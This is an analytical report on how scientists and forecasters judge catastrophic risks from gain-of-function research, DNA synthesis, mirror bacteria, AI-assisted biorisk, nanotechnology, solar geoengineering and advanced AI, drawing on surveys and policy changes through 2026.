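The record alone cannot show whether the precautions worked or there was little danger to begin with. NIH relaxed its rules considerably within a few years and no disaster followed, which suggests that the original danger was small. But this evidence comes from ordinary genetic engineering, so it is a weak guide to the risks of experiments that deliberately make a pathogen more dangerous.

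### The gain-of-function dispute

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets. This was gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. The scientists wanted to understand how harmful viruses come to spread between people. Nathan and Hyams recount that the popular press wrote of a doomsday virus, some scientists raised concerns, and the journals held back the papers. Flu researchers then voluntarily stopped such work until January 2013. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the US government issued new rules in February 2013.

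By 2014 the two sides had organised. The Cambridge Working Group, whose founders included the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, wanted scientists to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until someone had quantitatively compared the risks, the benefits and safer alternatives. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that laboratories could do the work safely and that it was essential for understanding infectious disease.

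In a 2014 paper, Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated the danger by multiplying past rates of infection among laboratory staff by the chance that one infection would spread widely. They put the chance of a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1% for each laboratory in each year of work. If ten laboratories worked for ten years, the chance of at least one pandemic would be about 1% at the lower rate and about 10% at the higher rate. Lipsitch and Inglesby also estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. The probability varies only tenfold, so most of that range comes from uncertainty about how deadly the escaped virus would be.

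Fouchier answered that the critics overstated the likelihood of an escape and ignored recent improvements in biosecurity. Much of this disagreement is about which laboratories to count. Accident records from many laboratories include some with worse equipment and training than his, but an estimate based on one laboratory's precautions leaves out failures that nobody there has thought of.

The two sides also disagreed about the benefits. Supporters said the experiments show which changes in wild viruses to watch for and help with vaccine design. Critics thought safer methods could provide most of that knowledge. Some synthetic biologists still favour making viruses in advance. In *A forum on synthetic biology*, a published discussion among leading figures in the field, Freemont said it would be good to make some viruses in laboratories and test how infectious they are before nature produces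 them. He was answering a question about public misconceptions, and he recommended "positive narratives". But other life scientists wanted to stop this kind of experiment, so the worry is hard to attribute to public misunderstanding.

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function work on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. In December 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case review.

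### From case-by-case review to a funding ban

For a short time, American policy had support from both camps. In May 2024 the White House expanded the range of studies that needed special review, though it went less far than a proposal from the previous year, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) asked people on both sides about the policy for the *New York Times*. Lipsitch gave it an A minus and complained mainly that the public would learn too little about the research under review. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University who had warned against impeding useful virus research, also welcomed the policy, though she thought its success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

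The new rules were due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Trump ordered agencies to suspend "dangerous" gain-of-function research and to write a stricter policy. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, while several other experts thought its wording was so broad that it could stop valuable, low-risk studies.

The stricter policy is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It bars federal agencies from funding research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the result could have "significant negative societal consequences". The seven include making a biological agent more harmful or more transmissible, weakening immunity to it, and re-creating an extinct agent. The policy applies to any biological agent, whereas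 earlier US rules relied on lists of agents. Projects that might produce such an outcome go to a single new review body, which advises the funding agency.

Scientists must declare in writing whether their proposal falls into either class. If a funded project turns out to meet the definition of banned research, they must report it within 24 hours, and they can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years if they fail to recognise the problem. Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves certain foreign institutions or people. The ban does not cover privately funded work, although institutions that take federal money must report any such work they host.

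In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of its kind. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports strong oversight but objected to the ban, which it expects to weaken the country's response to outbreaks. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted money for safer facilities and better training instead, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

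Lipsitch and Gronvall had both liked the 2024 rules but criticised the new ones. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch said officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall thought the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold and that about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

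The policy's definitions support the complaint about vagueness. A "significant" consequence could be a surge in hospital admissions that impairs a health system, which is far short of a global catastrophe. An outcome counts as potential if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", which the policy does not quantify. This wording may lead a cautious scientist facing a five-year penalty to avoid the whole area, and it could allow a lenient reviewer to approve almost anything. Agencies had 120 days, until mid-November 2026, to issue guidance for research institutions. The suspensions from 2025 continue until the guidance and the review body are in place.

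These reactions come from a few prominent people and one professional society, so they cannot show how many biologists would support a ban.

### Two expert panels on synthetic biology

Synthetic biology applies engineering methods to living things, for instance by building organisms from designed DNA. For *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study on the field's possible use in weapons. They approached 25 experts in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and 13 took part. Most of the panel worked on biosafety or biosecurity at public health institutes, universities, defence bodies, companies or non-profits. After interviews in February 2024, 12 of the 13 answered two rounds of questionnaires.

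The panel ranked five kinds of biological threat by how much each concerned them. The study converted the rankings into points:

| Threat | Points |
|---|---|
| Natural outbreak of a natural pathogen | 54 |
| Accidental release of a natural pathogen | 42 |
| Accidental release of a genetically modified pathogen | 39 |
| Deliberate release of a natural pathogen | 39 |
| Deliberate release of a genetically modified pathogen | 31 |

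The threat that prompted the study therefore ranked last. With only twelve respondents, the differences in the middle of the table mean little, but the gap between top and bottom is large. "Concern" also combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be, so the panel may have thought an engineered attack both improbable and devastating. However, eleven of the twelve thought that synthetic agents might overtake conventional ones in importance within 50 years, and eight of those thought it possible within ten years.

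The experts agreed that biosafety law was sufficient as of 2024 but would not keep up with the science. They ranked raising awareness and training research staff as the most effective measure, though they could not agree on how to raise awareness. They agreed more firmly on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons.

Some of the agreement in the study is weaker than the word "consensus" suggests. Sabra and colleagues counted a "weak tendential consensus" when at least 75% of answers fell within three neighbouring points on the scale. Three points cover more than half of a five-point scale, and they cover all of the three-point scale used for three questions, so any set of answers to those questions would meet the threshold.

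An earlier panel was broader but asked about much milder dangers. Cummings and Kuzma (2017), in *Societal Risk Evaluation Scheme (SRES)*, interviewed 48 experts and obtained complete survey answers from 35. About a third had expertise in chemistry, molecular biology or bioengineering, and the others included ecologists, lawyers, ethicists and officials. They rated four applications that might be in use in 10 to 50 years:

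- engineered microbes for mining;
- a partly biological device for detecting pollution;
- the revival of the extinct passenger pigeon;
- microbes that supply crops with nitrogen.

How controllable and familiar an application seemed was important to its overall rating. Psychologists have found that the same two factors influence how the general public judges risk, so expertise did not remove their effect. Cummings and Kuzma deliberately recruited both enthusiasts and sceptics, so their study cannot be used to estimate the field's average opinion.

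### Screening DNA orders

The accidents and attacks that worried the German-speaking panel could both involve synthetic DNA. The panel named benchtop DNA synthesisers, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory, among the three advances most likely to cause biosecurity problems within ten years. Companies that sell DNA can check whether an order matches part of a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it.

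Scientists called for such checks long before governments did. Reports linked to the field's conferences in 2006 and 2007 showed that some suppliers did not routinely screen orders. *Four suggestions for addressing public concern regarding synthetic biology* recounts that participants proposed that researchers boycott those firms. Several large companies then formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common protocol for screening sequences and customers. The Warwick interviewees admired this voluntary system.

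About a fifth of orders fall outside the consortium, and they are hard to reach by voluntary means. Screening costs money, so a company that skips it can charge less, and customers with something to hide will seek it out. Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole US market, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers and wants such a law. The suppliers have a commercial reason to support it, because firms that already pay for screening would gain if their rivals had to pay too.

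On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced its 2024 screening framework with a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. A federal standards agency will test the screening systems. Benchtop machines must not run a job unless a verified screener has authorised it.

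However, private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to join. Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close that gap. NTI wants legislators to merge them into one law that covers every supplier.

### The warning against mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things mostly use only one form of each. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which may be useful in medicines. Nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium, which would be built entirely from such molecules.

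In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Mirror bacteria might evade immune systems, which recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules. They would find less food in nature than ordinary bacteria do, but might still spread because they would have no natural predators, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The 38 wrote that scientists should not create such organisms without "compelling evidence for reassurance", as quoted in Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to create them, whereas in the gain-of-function dispute critics had to show that the research was dangerous.

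Some of the 38 had been leaders in the attempt to build mirror life, including recipients of a $3 million grant that the US National Science Foundation awarded for the purpose in 2019. Two of the 38, the synthetic biologists Kate Adamala and John Glass, told colleagues in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that the organism was not worth the risk. Inglesby, who had estimated the odds of a laboratory pandemic ten years earlier, also appears in the author list in JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria*.

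The people with the most influence over mirror life used that influence at least a decade before the technology could exist, the reverse of the Collingridge misalignment that Nathan and Hyams described. They had something to lose, which makes their concern more credible. Giving up mirror bacteria was unusually easy, though, because no industry depended on them and researchers could keep working on mirror molecules without making a living cell. Scientists who enhance flu viruses would have to give up much more.

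The signatories thought that someone could build a mirror bacterium within 10 to 30 years, several of them wrote for Think Global Health. They do not believe anyone is trying now. Some scientists have since pushed for a ban or heavy restrictions, according to *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026), but 虎嗅网 reports that researchers are divided over a ban at this stage.

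Deciding which research to restrict is a large part of the difficulty. The enzymes that copy mirror-image genetic material could help chemists develop drugs, but they are also parts that a mirror cell would need. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that laboratories had already built several such parts. It warned that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, and so accessible to more people, BBC Science Focus reported. Banning only the finished organism would not stop that progress, but extending the ban to the parts would halt useful chemistry to prevent something that may be decades away.

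The signatories have continued the discussion through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop on the science, risks, benefits and governance of mirror biology. The National Academies published the proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). The Institut Pasteur and the University of Manchester have also hosted meetings or talks.

The clearest policy result so far is a footnote in the July 2026 US policy that counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research and so bars federal funding for it. No government has yet passed a law against creating them.

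### Forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics

AI may change how many people can cause an outbreak. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters about large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The experts came from leading biology laboratories, a professional consortium, think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity. People who attend such workshops may be more worried than most biologists. Both groups estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then how that chance would change if AI reached certain levels of skill.

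*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own study, reports that the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting virology experiments. Superforecasters gave similar answers. If these rates held for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one. Most of these epidemics might fall well short of a global catastrophe, since the threshold of 100,000 deaths is a hundredth of the 10 million that Bostrom and Cirkovic counted as clearly qualifying.

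Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute and the non-profit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. The experts had estimated the risk at 1.5% if AI reached that level, but they thought this unlikely to happen so soon. Now that it has, they might conclude that AI is more dangerous than they had thought, or that the test is a poorer guide to danger, so their estimate might no longer be 1.5%.

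The study's experts also estimated how far safeguards would reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. Two safeguards together lowered that estimate to 0.4%, removing about nine tenths of the increase. Under the first, AI companies would keep their most capable models proprietary and make them harder to trick into giving forbidden help. Under the second, the law would require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The American policy of November 2026 falls short of that requirement because it binds only buyers with federal funding.

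A later experiment by the non-profit Active Site tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. One group had internet access only, while the other could also use language models from mid-2025, some without their usual biological safeguards. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% in the AI group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

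Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The median forecasts were:

| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
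| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' predictions were the furthest from the trial's result, although they knew the work best. They may have forgotten how hard the tasks are for a beginner, but the groups were small, and Parry and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from a single trial.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters saw the results and answered again. Their median estimate for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, thirty left it unchanged and nine raised it. This survey also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. In the first round, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

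Experts had therefore underestimated AI's performance on a written test and overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. This weakens the case for inferring a rise in epidemic risk directly from test scores, at least for models from mid-2025, which newer ones have since surpassed. The forecasters expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If 25% succeeded with AI in a repeat and 5% without it, the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%.

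## Scientists' views on nanotechnology and solar geoengineering

In surveys, nanoscientists and climate experts have answered questions about both dangers and policy. Their answers give a better indication of why one scientist supports a rule that a colleague opposes than statements from prominent biologists do. Nanotechnology means materials and devices built at the scale of billionths of a metre. By 2007 it was already in some sunscreens and food containers, though there was little research on whether the particles were safe.

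### Nanoscientists compared with the public

Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007), in *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, put identically worded questions to 363 nanotechnology scientists and engineers and 1,015 other adults, all in the United States. They found the scientists and engineers through a set of more than 90,000 papers, writing to the roughly 1,000 US-based authors whose work other papers had cited at least five times. About 40% replied.

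The scientists expected more benefits than the public did, and they worried less about five of the seven dangers on the list: loss of privacy, use by terrorists, an arms race, job losses and self-replicating robots. They worried more than the public about health and pollution, though only a minority of them held each concern. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Nanotechnology Survey* (2007), more than 30% of the scientists were concerned about human health, compared with 20% of the public, and 20% were concerned about new kinds of pollution, compared with 15% of the public.

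In earlier disputes over nuclear power and genetically modified food, scientists usually saw less danger than the public did. *Risks and nanotechnology* (Siegrist, Wiek and colleagues, 2007) found the same pattern for nanotechnology in a small Swiss comparison of 46 experts and 375 lay people. Scheufele and colleagues think the American scientists differed from this pattern partly because they had followed a debate the public had missed. Scientific bodies were calling for more safety research, and an environmental group had lobbied regulators over silver nanoparticles, while the press mostly covered the benefits.

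The reversal is limited to those two dangers. Ho, Scheufele and Corley (2011), in *Value predispositions, mass media, and attitudes toward nanotechnology*, found that the public judged the overall risks greater and the benefits smaller than experts did, and was less willing to fund the field. To judge the risks, the public used religious beliefs as a mental shortcut, while experts used their trust in scientists. The experts' shortcut could make a whole field complacent if the scientists they trust are wrong.

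### Self-replicating machines

All of this concerns ordinary harms. A "new health problem" might be lung disease among factory workers, and the survey included no questions about how many people would suffer or whether civilisation could be at risk.

Self-replicating robots are the only item that resembles a global catastrophe. In this scenario, often called "grey goo", microscopic machines build copies of themselves from whatever material is around them, and the copies do the same until they have consumed much of the living world. It was the lowest-ranked danger in both groups, with about one in twenty researchers and one in ten members of the public seeing it as a risk, according to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Public and Researchers Hold Different Views of Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009).

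One in twenty is about 18 of the 363 scientists. More than a third of the sample were chemists, who should have some idea of what such a machine would need to work, so their lack of concern is some evidence that the risk is low. But the survey didn't ask for probabilities or reasons, so a scientist who thought the scenario impossible could have ticked the same box as one who gave it a one-in-a-thousand chance this century, which would be an alarming risk.

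### Which nanoscientists wanted regulation

In 2009 Corley, Scheufele and a colleague used the same 363 questionnaires to find out which scientists wanted rules for their own field. According to UW–Madison, Scheufele's university, scientists thought mainly about risks and economic values when they considered regulation, whereas the public thought mainly about benefits.

The analysis measured support for regulation by summing each scientist's agreement with two statements, that academic nanotechnology research should be regulated and that commercial nanotechnology research should be regulated. It then introduced possible explanations in three steps and recorded how much more of the variation in support each step explained.

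| Factors added | Further variation explained |
|---|---|
| Gender, discipline, political and social values | 15.7% |
| Overall perceived risk and benefit | 6.8% |
| Particular risks and benefits | 9.4% |

The order of the steps affects the figures, so the table doesn't establish that values matter more than overall perceptions of risk. If economic conservatives also tend to see less danger, the figure for the first step includes the variation that both factors explain. Together the three steps explain about 32% of the variation, so most of the disagreement among these scientists has some other source.

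Scientists who saw more risk were more supportive of regulation. Apart from job losses, this was true of every specific danger, including tiny robots, which few scientists feared. Economic conservatives were less supportive, as were men and those who agreed that advancing the technology quickly mattered more than protecting society from unknown risks. Social conservatism made no significant difference. Materials scientists were the most supportive discipline.

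Scientists' views of nanotechnology's overall benefits did not predict whether they supported regulating it. Corley's explanation, in the university's summary, is that nanoscientists see regulation as a way to protect the public. The survey had no question about this, so the explanation is a guess, but it is consistent with the finding about benefits.

However, perceiving a risk was not enough to make scientists favour new regulation. Terrorist use was among their greatest worries, and those who feared an arms race were especially likely to favour regulation. Yet the sample as a whole rated the military as one of the two areas where existing rules were closest to sufficient. They saw the greatest need for new rules in privacy, human enhancement, medicine and the environment. Scientists may oppose a new rule on a danger they take seriously because someone already seems to be dealing with it.

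They were also slightly more willing to regulate companies than universities, and one senior academic in the Warwick interviews shared this preference. Commenting on the political findings, Scheufele warned officials that scientists advising them on unsettled questions will give them "both their professional judgment and their personal views", as quoted in NISE Net's *What makes you think*.

### The danger of stopping geoengineering

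A catastrophe from solar geoengineering is easier to take seriously than one from nanotechnology. The leading proposal is to spray reflective particles, usually sulphates, into the stratosphere. Volcanoes have shown that such particles cool the planet. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, surface temperatures fell by about 0.5°C the following year. *Climate experts’ views on geoengineering depend on their beliefs about climate change* (Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger, 2019) cites cost estimates in the tens of billions of dollars a year, low enough for one country to act alone.

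The particles fall out of the stratosphere within about a year, so the spraying would have to continue. The greenhouse gases would remain, and their warming effect would grow for as long as emissions continued. If the spraying stopped, the warming it had masked would appear quickly. As a hypothetical example, if the particles were masking 1°C of warming and greenhouse gases were adding 0.2°C per decade, a sudden stop could bring much of fifty years' warming in a decade or so, leaving farmers and ecosystems little time to adapt. The climate scientist Ken Caldeira and colleagues warned, based on an early computer simulation reported in Scientific American, that a sudden halt could make matters worse.

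Solar geoengineering would cause rapid warming only if somebody deployed it on a large scale, something interrupted it, and nobody else was able or willing to take over. Because the spraying costs little, many countries could afford to resume it, which makes the last condition harder to meet. The most likely cause of a long interruption may therefore be another disaster, such as a major war, which the rapid warming would then make worse.

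### Damage at home and damage to the world

Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger surveyed 723 people from 153 countries, with a questionnaire that dates from around the time of the 2015 Paris Agreement. About 70% were negotiators at the UN climate talks. The rest were scientists involved with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Support was lower among the scientists on all three questions about geoengineering:

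| Position | Negotiators | IPCC scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Important to include in climate negotiations | 50% | 31% |
| More investment in research and development | 64% | 31% |
| Large-scale deployment in a "climate emergency" | 68% | 52% |

These percentages exclude people who gave no definite answer. Only 176 of the 213 scientists gave one on emergency deployment, and if the others count as not in favour, support falls from 52% to 43%. Even then, more scientists would use the technology in an emergency than wanted more money spent on developing it beforehand. This pattern is hard to defend as a policy and makes more sense as a reaction to the word "emergency", which can lead people to imagine that every other option has failed.

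Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger found that, with other factors held constant, experts who expected climate change to have very bad consequences for the world were 19 percentage points less likely to want more spending on geoengineering research. Dannenberg recounts in *The future of geoengineering* that the two had expected the experts most worried about climate change to be the most open to geoengineering. Expecting very bad consequences in one's home country made support for more spending 25 points more likely, so someone who expected both was only slightly more supportive than someone who expected neither.

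The link with home-country damage is easier to explain, because people from threatened countries have more to gain from rapid cooling. Respondents who are pessimistic about the world may also distrust governments. Those who expect countries to fail at cutting emissions may also expect them to fail at managing solar geoengineering together. The survey gives this explanation some support, since respondents with more confidence in countries' climate pledges were also more in favour of geoengineering research.

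But the home-country effect may be weak or absent among scientists. Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger report weaker results for the IPCC group alone and attribute them to its small size. However, expecting severe damage at home had an estimated effect of about zero on the scientists' views about including geoengineering in negotiations, compared with 14 points for the negotiators. Negotiators' job is to represent their country's interests, which may partly explain the effect among them.

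### The 2025 survey of IPCC contributors

*Climate scientists expect attempts to dim the sun by 2100* (Dinneen and Cuff, 2025) reports an anonymous *New Scientist* survey of researchers who had contributed to the latest IPCC assessment. Of the nearly 800 invited, 120 responded (about 15%), so participation bias could be large in either direction. Two thirds of respondents expected a country or private group to attempt large-scale solar geoengineering by 2100, and 81% wanted a new international treaty to govern it (SRM360, *Climate Scientists Expect SRM Deployment Attempt This Century*).

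Only 21% agreed that the world should consider deployment if warming were certain to pass 2°C, and 64% disagreed. By contrast, 52% of IPCC scientists would have favoured deployment in an emergency, which is a stronger position than being willing to consider it. Scientists may have become more opposed over the decade, but the wording probably explains much of the gap, because a scientist can expect 2°C of warming without regarding it as the kind of emergency the earlier question described.

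When asked about the most serious risks, 80% of respondents chose unknown consequences, 74% environmental ones, 72% social or political ones and 68% a loss of support for cutting emissions. Sudden termination was not on the list, so the results do not show how many respondents had it in mind. As with nanotechnology, the survey measures concern about the technology but does not isolate concern about its most catastrophic scenario.

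Interviews also found little support for deploying solar geoengineering. Kravitz, Yoder and colleagues (2026) spoke to 63 climate experts in the United States and India in 2021 for *Expert Perceptions of the Viability and Importance of Solar Geoengineering*. Only 3%, or about two people, supported deployment, while 35% opposed it and most wanted more research. These experts came from many disciplines and did not necessarily specialise in geoengineering, but specialists seem no keener. In *Do climate engineering experts display moral hazard behaviour*, Merk, Poenitzsch and Rehdanz (2018) asked experts to divide a climate budget. Those who studied solar geoengineering did not take money from emissions cuts to fund it. Experts also saw larger risks in stratospheric particles than lay people did.

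### More research or a non-use agreement

Scientists disagree about whether to study solar geoengineering, even when they agree that nobody should deploy it now. In an open letter quoted in SRM360's *Scientists call for more climate intervention research*, the signatories call for more research, arguing that it will let societies tell harmful ideas from effective ones. In the 2025 survey, a third of respondents said slow progress on cutting emissions had made them more supportive of research, and almost half supported small outdoor experiments. One in ten had avoided the subject to protect their reputation.

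Sixty policy experts called on governments to prevent the "normalisation" of solar geoengineering, arguing that its deployment "cannot be governed globally in a fair, inclusive and effective manner", as quoted in HOLO's *Experts Call for a Solar Geoengineering Ban*. The campaign for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement opposes some research as well as deployment, because it also objects to initiatives that explore such techniques as a climate policy option.

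Lisa Dilling of the Environmental Defense Fund told SRM360 that solar geoengineering research should not be seen as a step towards deployment. Four climate scientists quoted by CleanTechnica (2026) think much of the new funding is already such a step, because it goes to deployment engineering and too little goes to the underlying science. They want better science, so neither a ban on all research nor the research now attracting this funding would satisfy them.

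Positions have since moved further apart. In August 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026) argued against state and federal research bans in the United States. In September, a leading scientist argued that solar geoengineering should be a serious option, according to *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026).

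Davies (2026), in *Ideological divides around solar radiation modification geoengineering*, considered three explanations for opposition to research: fears about safety or governance, confidence that emissions will fall quickly, and concern about the kind of society that geoengineering may create or preserve. Davies found the third most plausible. If that is right, an experiment showing that the particles used are harmless would not change many opponents' minds.

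### From a perceived danger to a rule

The nanotechnology survey measured support for regulating research, while Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger measured experts' support for geoengineering itself, so their findings cannot be combined into one list of factors that lead scientists to favour regulation. In both fields, how much danger a scientist sees is a poor guide to their policy views unless we also know what the policy would protect and whom the scientist trusts to run it. Nanoscientists who saw more danger wanted more regulation, unless they thought existing rules were adequate. Climate experts who saw more danger in global warming were warier of geoengineering.

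Values are also linked to policy views in both fields. Economic conservatism predicted opposition to nanotechnology rules even after accounting for perceived risk, and Davies traces opposition to geoengineering research to ideas about a good society. The evidence consists of correlations from single surveys and Davies's interpretation, and policy preferences could also shape perceptions of risk. For example, a scientist who dislikes regulation may play down a danger that seems to call for it.

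Researchers who disagree about solar geoengineering can still support a treaty on it. In the 2025 survey, 64% of respondents opposed considering deployment at 2°C of warming, and 81% wanted a treaty. Even if all the opponents backed the treaty, almost half of the other respondents must have backed it too. A treaty could forbid deployment or set the terms for it, and the survey had no question about what the treaty should say, so each side could have imagined the version it preferred.

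## Surveys that ask AI researchers for the probability of extinction

AI researchers have been asked several times to estimate the probability of a global catastrophe, while none of the surveys on nanotechnology or solar geoengineering included such a question. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has led four surveys that ask AI researchers for an estimate, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The main questions have hardly changed.

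For the 2022 round, Grace's team wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 took part. In October 2023 the team added four venues and wrote to every author whose address it could find; 2,778 took part. The team published the results of both rounds in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

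The newest published answers are therefore three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since. For example, the respondents' combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, and AI did so in less than three. In October 2025, Grace described the results of the 2024 round as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys' methods, but AI Impacts does not appear to have released them since.

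### The questions and the headline numbers

Almost every respondent answered two questions about the worst outcomes. The first concerned high-level machine intelligence (machines that beat human workers at every task). Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist one day. The question was how "positive or negative" they expected the "overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run". They answered by dividing 100% among five outcomes:

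- extremely good, with "rapid growth in human flourishing" as the example;
- on balance good;
- more or less neutral;
- on balance bad;
- extremely bad, with "human extinction" as the example.

The second question came near the end and had three versions, which Grace and colleagues assigned at random. Each began "What probability do you put on" and included the phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Dots replace that phrase in the table.

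| Rest of the question | Respondents in 2023 | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances causing …" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing …" | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| "future AI advances causing … within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

On the long-run question, respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%, and 38% of them gave it at least 10%. Across the four wordings, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% to an outcome about as bad as extinction.

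The median answer can be 5% while the mean is 9%. Suppose five researchers give probabilities of 0%, 0%, 5%, 10% and 30%. The middle answer is 5%, and the mean is 45% divided by five, or 9%. Three of the five (60%) gave at least 5% and two (40%) gave at least 10%, close to the real shares of 58% and 38%.

If the most worried of the five had said 55% instead of 30%, the mean would be 14% and the median would still be 5%. Similarly, the mean in the surveys fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023 as high answers became rarer, while the median was 5% in both years, as it had been in 2016.

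The press mostly reported the median. A typical headline, Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity*, makes 5% sound like a shared estimate, but only one person in five in the invented group believes it. The real answers were also widely spread, and Grace and colleagues found substantial disagreement on almost every question.

The median can also exaggerate small differences, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. Between the first two versions in the table, the share of respondents giving at least 10% rose by only four percentage points, which could be chance, but the rise took that share past one half, so the median doubled from 5% to 10%.

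### How much depends on the wording

The higher median for the second version is also odd because that version cannot describe a more probable event. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, and the first version covers them all. No respondent was inconsistent, since each saw only one version. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

The means differ more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the first version and 9% for extremely bad outcomes on the long-run question, even though "extremely bad" sounds like the wider category. The answer format may explain this. On the long-run question, respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, so they can raise the probability of the worst one only by lowering the others, whereas on the first version they enter a single probability.

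Questions about timing produced a far bigger gap. In every round, the forecasts for automating all tasks and for automating all occupations were decades apart, though the milestones are nearly equivalent. These are the years in which the combined forecasts reached 50%:

| Round | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
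| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities in their preprint. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents had considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem more distant. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions were to consider only what was feasible.

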